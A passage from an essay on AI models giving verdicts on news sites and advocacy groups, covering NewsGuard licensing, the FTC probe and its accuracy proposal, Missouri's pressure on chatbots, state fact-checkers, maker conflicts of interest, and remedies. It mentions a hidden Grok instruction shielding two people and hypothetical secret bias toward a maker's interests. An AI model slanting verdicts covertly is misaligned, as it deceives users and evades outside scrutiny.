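Users can remove NewsGuard's browser extension, but they have less control over scores licensed to an AI company because they may never learn that a score kept a site out of an answer. Suppose an AI company excludes every news site that scores below 60. If NewsGuard decides that a site with 65 points no longer discloses its owner properly, the site falls to 57.5 and disappears from the assistant's answers. NewsGuard can truthfully say that it never told anyone to exclude the site, and the AI company can say that it made no judgement about it. Every AI company that used the same scores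 and cutoff would drop the site on the same day. Most advocacy groups have no NewsGuard score, so a company that wanted to screen them the same way would need another supplier.

### Pressure on a rater

Governments can put pressure on the rater instead of the AI company. On 20 May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which takes NewsGuard's side, quotes the company as saying that the order covered all documents about its ratings, the names of all its customers, and reporters' notes and sources.

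In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave the official reason for the investigation, which was to find out whether anyone had organised boycotts or other collusion. That can be a legitimate concern, because competing agencies may be breaking competition law if they agree to avoid a site, even though a single advertiser that avoids it because of its rating is making a business decision. But NewsGuard only publishes an opinion, and it says its share of the market for steering advertisers away from unsuitable sites is below 0.1%.

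NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 40,000 pages in seven months before suing the agency in February 2026. The *Complaint* (2026), filed by the free-speech group FIRE on NewsGuard's behalf, denies that the ratings are partisan, but argues that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if the ratings were. The FTC had also attached conditions to a merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG. In Techdirt's view, those conditions amount to a government blacklist of NewsGuard.

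On 17 April the FTC dropped its demand because, according to the Washington Times (2026), three other advertising companies had agreed not to collude in using NewsGuard or other raters to decide where to buy space. The judge then refused NewsGuard an injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the investigation restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). By early October, appeal judges had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*), and they appear not to have ruled yet.

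The FTC also demanded documents from Media Matters for America, a liberal advocacy group that monitors conservative media. The group had reported in 2023 that advertisements for large companies were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. In this case, a federal judge blocked the demand and wrote that government retaliation against people for taking part in public debate "should alarm all Americans", as MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports. The FTC appealed.

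Even a rater that wins in court has spent months answering the government, and its customers have had a reason to leave. An AI company that licenses ratings would have to expect the same, which is another reason to keep the evidence behind each rating.

### Missouri's demand

Officials have also gone directly to AI companies. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, saying that their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, he threatened the companies with a claim of deceptive business practices and demanded all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "curated response".

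The ranking was a verdict on a politician's record, not on a source's credibility, but Bailey could make the same argument if an assistant gave a poor rating to a campaign group he liked. Two historians could agree on every fact about five presidents and still rank them differently, yet Bailey treated the ranking as a matter of "objective historical facts".

Two First Amendment scholars told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the gun-rights group against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop serving it. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that Bailey likewise couldn't use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how chatbots rank Trump. The NRA ruling protects liberal advocacy groups from conservative officials as much as it protects conservative groups from liberal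 officials.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford pointed out that the legal rule hardly matters if companies prefer to appease officials. None of the four companies publicly defended its right to publish the ranking, at least in the first days. A company can quietly change an answer without a court order, which would leave outsiders with no decision to appeal.

### The proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC set out a broader theory in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which proposes applying the ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. Trump had ordered the agency to write it, mainly as an argument against state laws such as Colorado's that might lead companies to alter truthful answers. The FTC (2026) voted two to none to publish it.

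A business practice is deceptive under this law if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her. The FTC's argument has three steps:

1. AI companies claim, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the most accurate answers they can.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect accuracy.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards an undisclosed goal, such as a political one, misleads them.

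On the FTC's theory, it would be deceptive for an AI company that opposes new roads to train its assistant to call every pro-bypass group unreliable, whatever its record, and advertise the assistant as accurate. The theory wouldn't apply if the assistant called Parents for Safe Streets unreliable because it had confused the group with another one, since the FTC excludes errors caused by the technology's limits. Inside Privacy (2026) lists changes made under political or public pressure among the FTC's examples of possible deception, so a company that secretly moved Trump up its ranking to satisfy Missouri might have got into trouble with the FTC.

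The company could avoid liability by telling users what it was doing. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and a single notice might not be if later advertising contradicted it. So the anti-road company might need to say near each verdict that its assistant favours groups that oppose road building.

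Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to Ferguson's predecessor, reads the proposal narrowly in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. He points out that the legal analysis covers what companies say about their models, not the models' output. A company could make its chatbot as left-wing as it liked, provided it didn't claim or imply otherwise. But the FTC thinks every AI company implies neutrality, so the narrow reading still leaves the agency a lot of power.

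Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the FTC can't police a claim to be accurate without policing accuracy itself. They cite a 2004 complaint that Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The FTC's chairman at the time, a Republican, declined to act because he couldn't assess the slogan without assessing the news. They also argue that answers to questions are mostly not commercial speech, the only kind the FTC may regulate, and that the required disclosures would be unconstitutional compelled speech. They make an exception for an assistant that recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest.

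Their objection is strong for verdicts on groups. The invented rater in the first section gave Parents for Safe Streets 45 or 80 out of 100, depending on the weights. To decide whether an assistant had distorted the group's rating, the FTC would first have to choose the right weights. It would have a stronger case with evidence of intent. Investigators could read the Grok instruction and see that it protected two named people, without having to decide how honest either of them is.

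Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on technology and civil liberties, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that there is no unaltered model to return to, because developers have to choose which answers to reward before a model is useful. They compare the policy to an agency ordering a newspaper to change its editing or print a warning about its ideology. A later FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science. The groups accept that a few companies may control too much of the AI industry, but want the FTC to deal with that through competition law.

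Public comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version. The proposal may still influence companies. A refusal is less likely to seem slanted than a low rating, so a cautious company might stop its assistant from judging political groups.

### State fact-checkers

In some countries the government runs fact-checkers. Asmolov describes Russian projects, such as War on Fakes, that use the language of fact-checking to endorse official accounts and dismiss others. Russia also sponsors an international fact-checking network whose name closely resembles that of an independent one. The head of the state news agency TASS has said the network uses AI to identify false information, but Asmolov warns against taking the claim as proof that such a system works.

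In Iran, a correct fact-check was used to support a false verdict. Fact-checkers associated with the government correctly pointed out that someone had used AI to modify certain images of protests, then presented this as evidence that the protests were staged. An altered image is only weak evidence of whether thousands of people were in the street. An assistant could make the same mistake with any campaign whose supporters share a doctored picture.

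Asking the public to take part doesn't prevent a government from controlling the verdicts. Russia's Lapsha.Media invites users to submit their own analyses of supposed fakes, and during the pandemic another state-sponsored project collected reports that contradicted official accounts, including casualty figures. Declining to give verdicts can also serve a government. In journalists' tests, Russian models often responded to sensitive topics with a claim of neutrality instead of an answer.

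The American cases are much milder. NewsGuard and Media Matters could take the government to court, and critics could publish their objections to the FTC's proposal without fear of prison. Russia has begun drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which would remove the easiest way for Russians to compare answers. Being able to compare answers and object probably protects readers more than any particular method of checking.

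### When the group opposes the assistant's maker

AI companies and their critics both pay for political campaigns, so a user may ask an assistant about a group that the assistant's maker funds or opposes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political network set up in 2025 to oppose candidates who favour strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. If a voter gets a leaflet from either group and asks ChatGPT or Claude who is behind it, the assistant's maker has an interest in the answer.

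Smaller groups have more to lose from an unfavourable verdict. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, and asked about their funding. If ChatGPT told users that such a group was unreliable, the group would reasonably suspect a motive, even if the verdict was fair. An AI company may also want its allies to look credible. TechFreedom and the Electronic Frontier Foundation took a position on the FTC's proposal that suits AI companies, so those companies' assistants have reason to be careful about vouching for either group.

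Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, ask but don't test how Claude's loyalty to Anthropic will affect its answers to researchers who are examining the company critically. Claude's constitution instructs it to assess Anthropic's conduct and policy positions as candidly as anything else, but that doesn't guarantee it will. The tests described earlier for bias towards a model's maker found mixed and mostly small effects, and none involved a verdict on a real campaign group.

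Even a small bias could matter because it would always push readers the same way. If a company's assistant answers questions about AI policy groups from a million people and shifts one in 200 towards the company's side, that is 5,000 people. An independent newspaper's mistakes about the same groups would be more likely to go in both directions.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish the criteria. xAI hadn't published Grok's instructions in February 2025, and users found the line about Musk and Trump only because Grok repeated it when they asked. A company should publish the instructions it is using, with the date of each change, and say whose ratings it licenses. The criteria also have to be specific. Mor and colleagues observe that broad standards leave more power to whoever applies them, which in this case is the model. Anyone can check whether an assistant followed "name the largest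 known funder of every group the user asks about", which isn't possible with "treat groups fairly". Publication reveals little about the influence of training, since a company can't list everything its model has learned.

A right of appeal would help groups that an assistant has misjudged. If an assistant had files on 100,000 groups and 2% of them appealed each year, at five hours per appeal, the company would need about six full-time reviewers, which it could easily afford. But an assistant writes a new answer each time, so a successful appeal has to make a lasting change, such as correcting a stored record that the assistant consults whenever the group comes up. If the group is a critic of the company, the reviewers should come from outside the company. Large groups with lawyers would probably use the process most, so the company should also accept a short message from a volunteer with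 a link to supporting records.

Outside auditors can look for problems that no single group would notice, but random checks are likely to miss a hidden rule that affects only a few groups. If a company secretly marked down 100 of 10,000 groups, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it marked down only five, the chance would be 14%. The Grok instruction protected just two people. Auditors should therefore read the instructions and change logs as well as testing answers, and should always include the company's owners, funders, allies and critics in the sample.

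Using several raters makes it harder for one organisation to control the result, if the raters don't copy one another. If users choose the raters, many will probably pick ones that share their politics, since Asmolov finds that people already settle into such fact-checking bubbles. He would rather have AI show competing accounts of an event and the assumptions behind each, without treating them all as equally supported. This proposal is close to the third position.

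Recusal means the assistant gives no verdict when its maker has a stake. A very broad rule would be unworkable, since AI companies have interests in energy, copyright, employment law and the local politics of every town where they want a data centre. A narrower rule could cover groups that the company or its executives fund, groups that campaign for or against the company, and groups it faces in court. The assistant would have to apply the rule to the company's allies as well as its opponents, or users would take silence about a group as a sign of distrust.

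An assistant that declines to give a verdict over a conflict of interest should still report the facts, because a company would often be glad to have its assistant say nothing about who funds its allies. The assistant could disclose the conflict, report the funders and any checked claims, and suggest that the user also ask a competitor's assistant. Journalists do something similar. The Platformer column on Missouri's demand begins with a disclosure that its author's boyfriend works at Anthropic, and then discusses AI companies.
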